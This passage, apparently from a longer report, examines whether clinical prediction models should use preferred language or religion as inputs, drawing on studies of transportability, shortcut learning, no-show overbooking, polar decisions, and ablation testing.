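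Care can also change while the patients stay the same. If a hospital starts a telephone interpreting service the year after a developer trains a model, the model's weight for language may be out of date before anyone uses the model. The weight also depends on which outcome the model predicts. Ford and colleagues cite Canadian data in which inpatients who don't speak English had an 18% to 30% higher risk of harm, but Dempsey, Raucher and colleagues write in *Preferred Language and Inpatient Mortality* that earlier research found no difference in inpatient deaths after adjustment.

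### The same code, recorded differently

The answer to a question about religion depends heavily on the wording. In the sample behind *Religion and survival among European older adults*, 87% of people reported an affiliation, but only 14% had taken part in a religious organization in the past month. If one hospital asks "What is your religion?" and another asks "Are you active in a faith community?", "none" will describe a small minority of patients in the first and most patients in the second. *Religion, a social determinant of mortality?*, which followed older Americans for ten years, avoided this problem by measuring affiliation, attendance and importance separately, but few hospitals would ask about all three.

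Language fields vary too. *Ascertaining the Francophone population in Ontario* compared the language recorded in home care and long-term care databases with people's survey answers. Agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.75 for the language people spoke at home and 0.66 for the first official language they spoke. Both are reasonable definitions of a French speaker, but they select different people.

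Recording errors can make a constant effect look as if it varies. The language fields at the two Toronto hospitals identified 81% and 12% of the patients who preferred a language other than English. If the true odds ratio were 1.8 at both hospitals, a fifth of patients preferred another language, and each hospital wrongly recorded 3.5% of its English speakers as preferring one, the odds ratio in the data would be about 1.6 at the first hospital and 1.2 at the second. A model weight estimated at either hospital would then be wrong for the other.

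The values recorded for a marker can change within one hospital. According to MIMIC's documentation, the language values changed between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-IV also has no religion column, so a model that relied on that column could not run on the newer data as designed.

### What a blank means

A blank language field may mean that a clerk forgot to ask, that the patient refused, or that the patient was unconscious. Mount Sinai in New York had four codes for a missing language: "null," "language not listed," "need to collect," and "unable to communicate." Dempsey and colleagues found that patients with one of these codes died more often than those with a recorded language, and their early results suggest that the code often reflected how ill a patient was on arrival. A model trained there would predict a higher risk of death when the language is missing. In a hospital where the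 language is missing because busy clerks forget to ask, the model would raise the predicted risk of healthy people.

The languages spoken by patients with no recorded language also differ between hospitals. *Limited English Proficiency and Sepsis Mortality by Race and Ethnicity* reports a Boston chart review of 57 sepsis patients with no recorded language, of whom 51 were proficient in English and four were not. A similar chart review at Mount Sinai has so far put the non-English share at 28%, compared with 17% in the original records.

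Missing entries may have distorted a recent heart failure model. *Explainable mortality prediction models incorporating social health determinants and physical frailty* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses MIMIC data on 12,856 intensive care patients. Primary language was the 13th most important input for predicting death in the hospital, the 4th for death within 90 days and the 2nd for death within a year. By the paper's counts, about 26% of the non-English group who left the hospital alive died within a year, compared with 6% of English speakers.

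That gap is suspiciously large, and so is the non-English group. It makes up 37% of patients, while Zhang and colleagues' study of notes from the same hospital found about 16%. The team may have counted patients with no recorded language as non-English. The data also combined MIMIC-III records from 2001 to 2008 with later ones from MIMIC-IV, which, according to MIMIC's documentation, dropped dates of death outside the hospital. If language was missing more often in the older records, the non-English label would partly identify patients from the years when the data included deaths outside the hospital. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why language became so much more important for predicting deaths after discharge.

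Gao and colleagues tested the model on data from more than 200 other hospitals, where AUROC for in-hospital death fell from 0.836 to 0.769. Those hospitals differed in many ways, so the drop can't be attributed to language. Their data had no follow-up after discharge, so the team couldn't test the two outcomes for which language seemed to matter most.

### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no clinical basis. Group information can become a shortcut because it is often easier for a model to detect than the illness. Signs of early sepsis may be scattered across several vague notes, whereas "interpreter" is a single word. If sepsis was more common among patients with interpreters in the training hospital, a model can quickly reduce its errors by using that word, and learning the harder signs then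 improves its predictions less.

The best-known tests of this come from medical images. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect conditions such as an enlarged heart. To measure how much group information each model encoded, they froze its internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from them. Models that encoded more group information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they highlight. These correlations don't prove that the encoding caused the gaps, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may encode a group without using it.

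Several training methods shrank the gaps in the Boston data with little loss of AUROC, but the improvement often failed to carry over to X-rays from other places. Of 16 combinations of condition and group attribute, five showed a negative correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere, so models that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair on the other X-rays. Another three showed only a weak positive correlation. Overall AUROC transferred much more predictably, so a hospital that checked only AUROC could easily miss the loss of fairness.

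Yang and colleagues then asked which model a developer should pick without any data from the new site. Choosing the model that encoded the least group information led to smaller gaps between groups at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. This is useful advice, but only one of the five outside datasets recorded race, so the result for race is less certain than those for age and sex. Also, for at least one task, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, which matters a great deal if doctors act on the predicted risk.

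The study didn't cover language or religion, and X-rays presumably contain little trace of either. Clinical notes contain many traces of both, so the mechanism plausibly applies to models that use them, but the remedy may not. Yang and colleagues point out that some demographic variables are real causes of disease, as sex is for breast cancer, and that a model's reliance on them should match the true effect. A language barrier is also a real cause, at least in hospitals where it delays treatment.

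Later work on records and text has tested only parts of this argument. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) score each attribute on how strongly it is associated with the label and how easily a program can infer it from the data. A model is likely to use an attribute as a shortcut only if both scores are high. In a test on recognizing stigmatizing language in 5,201 passages from medical records, clinical specialty was more strongly associated with the label than race or sex for two of the three types of language. But obstetrics and gynecology had only women, and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black. A model could therefore treat groups differently by recognizing the department, and the pattern would change in a hospital whose pediatric patients were mostly White.

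The same team audited a table of 34,386 intensive care records and found that many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were missing values. They didn't test missing language or religion codes, but a model could detect these just as easily.

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), language models predicted better from patient records when the prompt included race, ethnicity and gender. The effect on fairness varied by dataset, and in one dataset adding this information widened both the racial and gender imbalances. According to the paper, the gains may come from unstable group-level shortcuts. The same could plausibly happen with religion and preferred language.

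Staff at different hospitals also word their notes differently. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (2026) tested a model trained on emergency triage notes in Melbourne at a second Australian hospital, where it performed worse, and compared the wording at the two sites. Triage notes are short and full of abbreviations that vary between hospitals. If a model had learned a weight for "interpreter", that weight would not apply in a hospital where nurses use an abbreviation instead.

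### When a marker helps a model travel

Sometimes the marker-blind model fails in the new hospital instead. Take the earlier example in which a fifth of patients have a 20% risk, the rest have a 10% risk, and a marker-blind model predicts 12% for everyone. Suppose the higher-risk group makes up three fifths of patients in a new hospital, raising the average risk to 16%. The marker-blind model still predicts 12%, so doctors who treat patients at a predicted risk of 15% or more treat nobody. The marker-aware model predicts the correct risks in both hospitals, and its net benefit rises from about 0.012 in the training hospital to 0.035 in the new one.

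The marker helps here because only the mix of patients changed. There was a hint of this in the other experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, who tested a skin-disease model from the United States on patients in Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from about 1 point to 13. The Colombian patients were somewhat older, and some skin conditions seemed about as common in both countries once the team controlled for age and sex. The frequency of other conditions still differed, and so did the images, so accounting for demographics could solve only part of the problem.

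Markers that reflect descent or birthplace are more likely to transfer between hospitals than markers that reflect care. *Development and validation of a prediction algorithm to identify birth in countries* describes a model that uses data from two large California health systems to identify patients born where tuberculosis is common. Preferred language, interpreter need and race or ethnicity were the strongest single predictors, and AUROC was 0.86 in the system where the team built the model. The link between a patient's language and birthplace doesn't depend on how well the hospital treats people, but it varies with migration and would be weaker in a city where families have kept a language for several generations.

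The chance that a person of Ashkenazi Jewish descent carries a harmful BRCA variant should be about the same in any hospital. But a religion field containing "Jewish" would be a much weaker sign of these variants in Israel than in New York, because a large share of Jews in Israel have no Ashkenazi ancestry.

### Telling the cases apart

A developer with data from several hospitals can train one model with the marker and one without it on all but one hospital, test both on the hospital left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Splitting patients at random doesn't test whether the marker works in a new hospital, because the same hospital's interpreters, forms and missing entries then affect both the training and test data. If the marker improves predictions in nearly every left-out hospital, it is probably capturing a relationship that holds across hospitals.

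The next step is to estimate the marker's weight separately in each hospital, keeping the other inputs the same. In the interpreter example, 1,000 patients per hospital would give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 2.8 for the hospital with an odds ratio of 1.8 and 0.6 to 1.7 for the hospital with an odds ratio of 1. These intervals overlap, and the difference could be due to chance. The developer would need about 2,700 patients in each hospital for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

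Checking calibration by group at each site shows which groups get inaccurate predictions. If predictions are too high by a similar proportion in every group, the new hospital probably just has a lower overall risk, and adjusting the model's baseline may be enough. If they are accurate for English speakers but too high for everyone else, the weight the model gives to language is a likely cause.

Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, checked a model from the records company Epic that predicts missed appointments. More than 142 health care organizations use it. Among 92,457 patients in north Texas, the ratio of predicted to actual missed appointments was 0.99, where 1 means the totals match. But the ratio was 0.86 for Black patients, 1.05 for White patients, 1.01 for Hispanic patients and 1.27 for everyone else. The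 last group included Asian and Native American patients along with people who gave no race or ethnicity, so it isn't clear which of them the model was wrong about. A hospital could run the same check by preferred language if its language field were accurate enough.

Leaving a marker out doesn't remove the need for these checks. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, moved models of hospital death between ten American hospitals. The models did not use race as an input, but their false negative rates for minority patients (Black, Hispanic and Asian) and other patients still differed by a median of 9 percentage points, with each group sometimes worse off. When the team combined the hospitals into four large regions, AUROC hardly fell between regions, but the median gap in false negative rates was still 4 points.

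A hospital adopting a model also needs patient outcomes to check the predictions against. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that hospitals adopting an imaging model usually have no expert labels for their own patients. Predictions of readmissions and missed appointments are easier to check, since the hospital only has to wait and count them.

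### Small groups

Some of the variation that Singh and colleagues found must be noise. One hospital had only 74 minority patients, and its results were very different from the others'. At typical death rates in these data, three to seven of the 74 would have died, so one more missed death would raise the false negative rate by 14 to 33 percentage points. The median gap also measures size without direction, so chance would keep it above zero even if every model were perfectly fair.

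Religious groups can be smaller still. If ten hospitals each had 50 patients of some faith, all with a true risk of 10%, the observed rates would typically range from about 4% to 16% by chance alone. A developer could easily mistake this variation for a change in the marker's meaning between hospitals. Combining the hospitals gives 500 patients and a much steadier estimate, but hides any real differences between them.

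Retraining on local data rarely solves the problem for groups this small. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) found that, even with all patients counted together, a single hospital needed a large sample before its own model performed nearly as well as one trained on pooled data from elsewhere.

A multilevel model is a compromise that pulls the estimate for each small group toward the average, most strongly for the smallest groups. Ford and colleagues used one to study recording errors in Toronto, where 21 of the 26 languages had fewer than five speakers each. They could then keep every language in the analysis instead of merging the rare ones into "other," but the estimates for individual languages were too uncertain to show that the record was more accurate for one than for another. The same method could estimate a language's effect on risk in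 each hospital, but the estimate for a language with four speakers would be based almost entirely on data from other patients.

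## How the purpose of a prediction changes the arguments

A hospital that has checked a model on its own patients still has to decide what to do about a high score. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will probably miss her next appointment. The high score helps her if the clinic phones to offer a ride, but hurts her if the clinic books a second patient into her slot. A group marker may have contributed equally to the score in both cases, but an argument for using it in one can fail in the other.

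### The no-show score

Epic's model for predicting missed appointments uses a patient's personal details, medical history, past use of care and the timing of the appointment. Clinics can use the score for targeted overbooking, which means giving a second patient the same slot as someone who probably won't come. If both come, the doctor has to see two patients in the time meant for one.

Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina of the University of California, San Francisco, described their experience with the tool in Health Affairs in January 2020. *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, gives ethnicity, financial class and body mass index as examples of the inputs, so religion and language may have been inputs too. The team worried that overbooking would divert care from people who were already marginalized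 and rebuilt the model without any personal characteristics.

The rebuilt model still used each patient's history of missed appointments. *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care* (Hoffman and Podgurski, 2020) explains that people living in poverty more often have trouble with transportation, child care or time off work, so the score still tracked socioeconomic status. When these patients did arrive, they were more likely to find someone else in their slot and to get a rushed visit.

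The San Francisco team then restricted what clinics could do with the score, allowing only steps that would help the patient. In the 12 clinics that used it, no-show rates fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the outreach from the effects of other changes that year.

Epic later removed race and sex from the model because of concerns about harm to marginalized groups, according to *No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With HIV* (Mason, Friedman and colleagues, 2023). The second version's 22 inputs don't include religion or language either, but include zip code, past no-show rate and the number of past emergency visits. For HIV appointments in Chicago, this version had an AUROC of 0.63, while a model that Mason and colleagues built with race and sex as inputs reached 0.78. They suggest that demographic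 information may help. But their model also used two HIV test results and was trained on the clinic's own patients, so we can't tell from the comparison what race contributed.

### Overbooking and phone calls

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studies how overbooking affects waiting times by race. Scheduling software makes the most efficient use of a clinic's day by putting the patients with the highest predicted no-show risk into double-booked slots or the slots right after them. For example, a clinic might book five patients into four half-hour slots, with two of them at 9:30. If both come, one waits half an hour, and the 10:00 patient may also start late. The 9:00 patient never waits, and the 10:30 patient rarely does. If Black patients have a higher predicted no-show risk, they get most of the bad slots, and those who keep their appointments wait longer.

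Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) compare four remedies in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*. They measure schedule quality by patients' waiting time and doctors' idle time and overtime, relative to the usual method.

| Remedy | Gap in waiting time between Black and other patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted risk | None | 14% |
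| Predict risk without socioeconomic inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Keep the full predictions, but minimize waiting for the racial group that would wait longest | Not significant | 1% |
| Keep the full predictions, but minimize waiting for the individuals who would wait longest | 8% | 4% |

Dropping inputs such as zip code and employment left a gap because, as in San Francisco, past no-shows still correlated with race. The third remedy nearly eliminated the gap with little downside, but it requires knowing each patient's race, so a clinic that deleted the race field to be fair could not use it.

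Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, calls the result "a rare win-win-win situation" in a news release carried by Social Work Today (2021). But the schedule still has double-booked slots, so some non-Black patients presumably wait longer than before. According to the release, the method could also work for groups defined by religion. However, the method requires two clearly defined groups, and a religion field with thirty values and many blanks doesn't provide them.

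Clinics can use the same kind of score to help patients attend. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a trial in 2022 among adults with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%. Schedulers phoned a random selection and offered transportation or a telehealth visit to patients who had trouble getting to the clinic. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that Black patients who got a call had a 36% lower no-show rate than those who did not, although race and ethnicity were not inputs to the model. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said in remarks quoted by TechTarget that automatic reminders miss many minority patients, who have less reliable internet access and use patient portals less.

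The trial is good evidence that calls help high-risk patients. It doesn't show whether adding race to the model would have improved the choice of whom to call, because it compared calls with no calls, not one model with another.

Using a prediction to help patients also depends on staff having time to do so. An English hospital trust bought an American no-show model after the supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from it, and asked staff to phone patients and offer support such as transport or an interpreter. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) found a significant drop in missed appointments in three of nine services. All three were also trying other ways to reduce missed appointments, and in one, staff had called only 3% of patients. For patients who prefer another language, the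 offer of an interpreter might remove the reason for missing the visit, as long as the caller can make the offer in a language they understand.

Whether an error hurts a group also depends on how the prediction is used. In Texas, Epic's model underestimated missed appointments among Black patients. If a clinic used the model to overbook, that error would put fewer Black patients in double-booked slots. If it used the model to decide whom to phone, they would get fewer calls, which is the harm Agovi and colleagues warn about. They also found that the score was weak for everyone, with an AUROC of 0.58, and that using it to choose whom to call was better than calling everybody or nobody only at some thresholds between 20% and 30%.

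Researchers still recommend using no-show predictions for both overbooking and outreach. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* proposes Epic's score for both, while *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* recommends support for high-risk patients and explicit safeguards against punitive use.

### High scores, low scores and accurate scores

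Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a prediction "polar" if patients would always prefer a score at one particular end. Someone who needs a scarce organ wants to rank high, and someone at risk of involuntary psychiatric commitment wants to rank low. A prediction is "non-polar" if the patient just wants it to be accurate. For example, someone deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, gains nothing from a risk estimate that is too high or too low.

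| Use of the prediction | What the patient wants | If the risk is too high | If the risk is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overbooking | A low score | A longer wait | A better slot |
| A limited number of phone calls | A high score | A call that wasn't needed | No call |
| Whether to take a statin | An accurate score | Needless pills | Missed prevention |

For non-polar decisions, Paulus and Kent argue that a model should include race when race adds important information. Leaving it out makes decisions worse for everyone, and often especially for minorities, because a race-blind model mostly reflects the majority. For polar decisions, patients have competing claims, so accuracy isn't enough. They compare this to lending, where they think it would be unethical to use race even if it substantially improved predictions of who will repay. Their paper is about race, but they say the discussion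 may extend to religion. They don't mention language, but the distinction doesn't depend on the marker.

They describe two ways to make polar decisions fairer. A developer can restrict the model to well-established causes of the outcome, leaving out race and its proxies. Alternatively, the developer can check which groups the model selects and adjust the selection. The San Francisco team started with something like the first approach, and the race-aware schedule is an example of the second. The two approaches conflict because adjusting the selection by group requires knowing the group.

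By this definition, a prediction used to assign phone calls is polar too if there aren't enough calls for everyone who would benefit. Restricting the no-show score to helpful uses therefore doesn't end the argument about fairness, although being wrongly passed over for a call is probably less harmful than getting a rushed visit. If the clinic's budget grew and it could afford enough callers, patients would no longer compete for calls, and the same prediction would become close to non-polar.

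Other predictions serve both kinds of decision at once. Paulus and Kent give the example of equations that estimate kidney function, which doctors use for transplant lists and drug doses. Older equations gave Black patients a higher estimate, meaning better kidney function, for the same blood test result. Suppose a hospital listed patients for a transplant at 20 or below, and the adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate from 19 to 22. The adjustment would keep her off the list. But if her true kidney function were 22, a drug dose based on 19 might be too weak, and if it were 19, a dose based on 22 might be toxic. Hoffman and Podgurski cite research suggesting that removing the adjustment may improve Black adults' access to care but may also exclude some kidney donors and affect drug treatment. A hospital could calculate a separate number for each purpose, but the record would then contain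 two estimates of the same patient's kidney function.

Using religion as a predictor can also help a patient in one decision and hurt her in another, even if the estimate is perfectly accurate. A Jehovah's Witness who is considering heart surgery needs an accurate estimate of her risk without transfusion, and her doctors can use it to plan treatment that raises her red cell count beforehand. If a surgeon also uses the estimate to decide which patients to accept, a high score could lead the surgeon to turn her down.

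### Small corrections and the action threshold

A marker changes care only for patients whose estimates it moves across the action threshold, and even for them the gain can be small. The next table shows 1,000 invented patients, 100 for each combination of group and marker-blind estimate. The marker-blind estimate is always 3 percentage points too low for group A and 3 too high for group B, while the marker-aware estimate is correct for both groups. Doctors treat patients with an estimated risk of at least 14%.

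| Marker-blind estimate | True risk, group A | True risk, group B | What the marker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7% | 1% | Nothing |
| 8% | 11% | 5% | Nothing |
| 12% | 15% | 9% | Group A now gets treatment |
| 16% | 19% | 13% | Group B no longer gets treatment |
| 20% | 23% | 17% | Nothing |

Adding the marker corrects all 1,000 estimates but changes treatment for only 200 people. Net benefit rises from 0.0186 to 0.0209, which is equivalent to about 2.3 extra correct flags per 1,000 patients. The gain is small because treating and not treating are equally good at the threshold, and each of the 200 patients is one percentage point away from it, so the wrong choice does them little harm on average. Measured in correct flags, correcting a patient's decision adds the distance between their true risk and the threshold, divided by one minus the threshold, which is 0.01/0.86 for each of the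 200.

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), by Coots and colleagues, found the same pattern in diabetes. Race-blind estimates were substantially miscalibrated by race and ethnicity, and adding other inputs, including family history, didn't fix this. But if screening costs $100, the race-aware model was worth only about $1.50 more per person than the race-blind one. That is close to the gain in the invented example, which would be $1.43 if treatment cost $100. The same reasoning applies to a language or religion field that makes small corrections.

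The gain can be much bigger when a marker greatly changes the risk of a few people. Suppose ten of the 1,000 patients had a true risk of 64%, and a marker-blind model estimated it at 12%. Correcting those ten estimates would add 0.0058 to net benefit, more than twice as much as the 200 changes in the table. A Jehovah's Witness with severe anemia might be such a patient.

The argument that small corrections hardly matter also fails for polar decisions. Suppose the 1,000 patients in the table are competing for 400 places in a care program, which go to those at highest risk. Adding the marker changes the decision for the same 200 people, so that 100 patients in group A gain a place and 100 in group B lose one. The program reaches only two more of the people who will have the outcome (74 instead of 72). But everyone wants a place, so patients near the cutoff are not indifferent, and those who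 lose a place lose its full value.

### From predictions to outcomes: a urine test for children

In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried to trace how removing race from UTICalc affects patient outcomes. UTICalc estimates the chance that a feverish child aged 2 to 23 months has a urinary tract infection. Children this young can't give a urine sample on request, so doctors have to use a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc recommends using one if the estimated risk is at least 2%.

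The first version included whether the child was Black as an input. The 2020 version kept race but added an alert when race had determined whether the result was positive, which flags children near the threshold. The 2022 version replaced race with past urinary infections and how long the fever had lasted.

Anderson and colleagues compared the first version of the model with the 2022 version. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. More than a quarter of the recommendations changed, and the share of infections detected became more equal between the groups. The team then estimated expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Unlike net benefit, this measure can give extra weight to a rare disaster. Expected utility fell only from 0.9504 to 0.9499.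 The team concluded that fairer predictions had not led to fairer outcomes.

The tiny change in the average fits the threshold argument, but the conclusion about fairness is less certain. The gap in expected utility between Black and other children fell by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007. Anderson and colleagues report that this change was not significant (p = 0.44), but it was about three times its reported standard deviation, which would normally be significant.

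The utilities are also based on what an insurer or patient might pay, so a needless catheter is weighted by its price rather than by the child's distress. For children who get neither a catheter nor antibiotics, the calculation uses the model's own risk estimate, so a version that underestimated their risk would look better than it was. Because the new version also gained two inputs, the comparison can't isolate the effect of race.

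### Arguments of principle

Many people object to group markers because using them means judging a patient by what other members of the group are like. A marker-aware model can, by design, give two patients different scores purely because of their groups, and the objection holds that it is wrong to treat people differently on that basis. That principle would rule out almost all prediction. As Paulus and Kent point out, a person's risk, unlike blood pressure, cannot be measured directly. A model can only estimate it from what happened to similar people, and age defines a group just as religion does.

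The objection must therefore also explain why religion or race is different from age. One plausible reason is that people have long used religion and race to deny others what they were entitled to. That is a strong argument against using them for overbooking, where a punctual patient waits because other people missed their appointments. It is a weaker argument against using them in a statin estimate, which takes nothing from anyone, although a wrong assumption can still do harm. *Diversity-in-a-dish*, a paper on stem cell models, notes that critics have called the use of race in individual diagnosis a form of racial profiling that can misdirect doctors' judgment. Doctors can often avoid relying on the average for a religious group by asking whether the patient fasts or accepts transfusions.

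Another argument for removing race from medical equations is that race is a social category and a variable should be included only for a biological reason. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski rejects the requirement for a biological reason. A variable can improve a prediction without causing the disease, and race may be informative for entirely social reasons. He accepts that knowing a patient's DNA and environment might make race irrelevant.

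Manski's argument is right about prediction, but an association that nobody can explain is risky to use in another hospital. It can also mislead doctors about the cause. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that algorithms using race as a stand-in for biology have led to inappropriate and harmful treatment. They want models to consider social and environmental factors, including structural racism. Manski's argument gives no reason to prefer race over such data when a hospital has it, but most hospitals have very little.

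*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* draws a more cautious conclusion from emergency department data. It warns that, without complete social data, including race could lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission, so race might be better used to check a model's fairness than to make predictions. The label, admission, is partly a doctor's decision, so a lower prediction for one group could reflect past decisions rather than lower need.

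Hardly anyone thinks that speaking Tamil is a biological trait, so the argument about biology is a weak objection to a language field. But a hospital might make a similar mistake by treating the higher risk of Tamil speakers as a fact about them when the cause is its own lack of interpreters.

The opposing argument is that doctors shouldn't knowingly give one group worse estimates. Its premises are that a patient making a decision is owed the best estimate the available information allows, and that the developer knows a model without the marker is wrong for the patient's group. The first premise is convincing when a patient is deciding whether to take a statin or have a screening test. It is less convincing when a hospital is rationing places, because patients then want a place, and a better estimate for one person can mean that another loses theirs.

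The second premise requires accurate labels, since label bias can make a worse model look better. Even when both premises hold, the diabetes study suggests that the average benefit may be small. But a small average benefit doesn't justify a few large errors, such as giving a severely anemic Jehovah's Witness a risk estimate that assumes she can have a transfusion.

### Trust, consent and what patients think

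Patients usually tell a hospital their language so that it can provide an interpreter, or their religion so that it can send a chaplain or the right meals. Critics can argue that using this information in a risk score is a new purpose that patients never agreed to, that patients who find out may lose trust, and that this harm outweighs the gain in accuracy. Patients often haven't agreed to the new use, but the same is true of using their age and address. The loss of trust matters more for language and religion because patients can easily withhold them. A patient who stops reporting her language to keep it out of a model may not get an interpreter.

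Evidence for the second premise is thin. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* mentions no research on what share of Americans object to the use of race in risk assessment. Manski suggests that those who object may fear, given the country's history, that others will misuse the information. In *Racial biases in healthcare*, one editor of a clinical reference tool worried that linking a disease to an ethnic group could lead doctors to make wrong assumptions and ask questions that damage their relationships with patients, but this concern is not evidence of how patients react.

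American patients tend to be more comfortable with predictive models for clinical purposes, such as diagnosis and treatment, than for administrative ones, and past experiences of discrimination affect their comfort. This roughly matches the distinction between non-polar and polar decisions, since administrative models are often used to decide who gets something or who waits. But patients who are comfortable with a model may not want their religion or language in it. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), it is also unknown how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities. Researchers could start with a survey about a no-show score that uses preferred language, telling half the respondents that a high score leads to a phone call and the other half that it leads to a double-booked slot.

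## Tests for deciding whether a marker should stay

Every argument about keeping a marker depends on how it changes the predictions, and for whom. The most direct test is ablation, in which the developer retrains the model without the marker and compares the marker-aware and marker-blind versions on patients held out of training. Both versions need the same training patients, settings and other inputs.

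Deleting the marker's term from a finished model, as in the Pennsylvania study of heart disease among people who use drugs, usually exaggerates the marker's contribution and isn't an ablation.

The comparison should cover error and calibration for each group as well as overall. Two models with identical inputs will differ a little if they are trained on different random samples of the same patients, so a developer should repeat the ablation on several random splits and check that the marker's effect is larger than this variation.

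Removing a marker can narrow or widen the gap between groups. In *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*, Yuan, Kumar and colleagues (2020) removed sex from a model that predicted length of stay in intensive care. Overall AUROC stayed at 0.68, while the gap between men and women shrank from 0.018 to 0.012. In a dataset on thyroid disease, removing age widened the gap between patients under 40 and middle-aged patients from 0.004 to 0.009. These differences are tiny, and the team warns that some of its results may not be statistically significant.

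### An ablation for delirium

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion common in intensive care. *Algorithmic bias in machine learning based delirium prediction* (Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues, 2022) used MIMIC-III data to compare a model that included sex, race and age with one that left out all three. Both had an AUROC of 0.87. The largest gap between racial groups was 0.03 with the markers and 0.01 without them. In a second dataset, from a St. Louis hospital, the gap was 0.02 with or without them.

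The gap in the MIMIC data widened partly because adding the markers raised AUROC for Hispanic patients from average to 0.02 above it. For Black patients, AUROC fell from 0.01 above average to 0.01 below. But only 27 Hispanic patients in the test data had delirium, so their AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.09. Tripathi and colleagues call differences as small as 0.01 statistically significant, probably because they treated 150 random redraws of the same patients as independent data.

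The team removed three markers at once, so the ablation can't show the effect of race alone. The researchers didn't test language, but they recommend doing so because diagnosing delirium is partly subjective. Staff look for delirium by asking patients questions and giving them instructions, so a language barrier could plausibly affect both the diagnosis and the predictions.

### Why importance scores aren't enough

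Many studies skip ablation and report importance scores, which measure how strongly each input influences a finished model. These scores can't replace ablation when inputs are correlated. Suppose one column shows that a patient prefers another language, a second shows that staff booked an interpreter, and the two always agree. A model that adds 0.6 to these patients' risk scores could attach all of it to language, all of it to the interpreter, or 0.3 to each. All three versions make identical predictions, but language looks important in the first and useless in the second. Ablation would show that retraining the model without language changes no predictions as long as the interpreter column stays.

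*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a personal attribute can leave accuracy unchanged for every group and still make explanations of the predictions better or worse. In one example, a model diagnoses pneumonia perfectly from X-ray findings. Adding the white blood cell count doesn't change its accuracy, but an explanation method now splits the importance between the two inputs, so a doctor can no longer tell that the X-ray was enough.

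Language ranks high in the heart failure model by Gao and colleagues, but that rank doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose without language. A low rank wouldn't settle the question either, because most importance scores average over all patients and can be low even when a marker has a large effect on a small group.

If ablating the language column doesn't change accuracy, the column is redundant, but the model may still be using the same information through the interpreter column. To find out whether language information matters at all, a developer has to remove its known proxies too.

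### A pain model that included language

*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues, 2023) provides rare evidence on a model with language as an input. The study used the records of 14,263 orthopedic surgery patients in Florida to predict whether a patient's average pain on the day after surgery would exceed 4 on a 0-to-10 scale. The model's AUROC was 0.71. Age and insurance were by far the most important inputs. Language contributed little, though only 229 of the patients (1.6%) did not speak English.

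The team divided each performance measure for patients who didn't speak English by the same measure for English speakers and counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as unbiased. By this standard, the model was unbiased for language. It correctly predicted about 75% of high-pain cases among patients who didn't speak English and 82% among those who did, a ratio of 0.91.

This is weak reassurance. The model missed 25% of high-pain cases in the non-English group and 18% among English speakers. At the lowest detection ratio the team would accept, it could have missed 34% in the non-English group, nearly twice the rate for English speakers. That group included only 120 high-pain patients, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 82%. Among women who didn't speak English, the detection ratio was outside the acceptable range. Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed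 the 0.8 threshold from hiring practices and that medicine may need a different one.

They also tried weighting patients differently in training to balance the language groups, but this widened the detection gap, moving the ratio from 0.91 to 1.35. Since no detection rate can exceed 100%, the new model must have caught at most 74% of high-pain cases among English speakers.

The study compares groups within one model. It doesn't include a version of the model trained without language, so it can't show whether including language helped or harmed anyone. A model that performs worse for one group than for another can still be the best available model for both.

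### The fair use conditions

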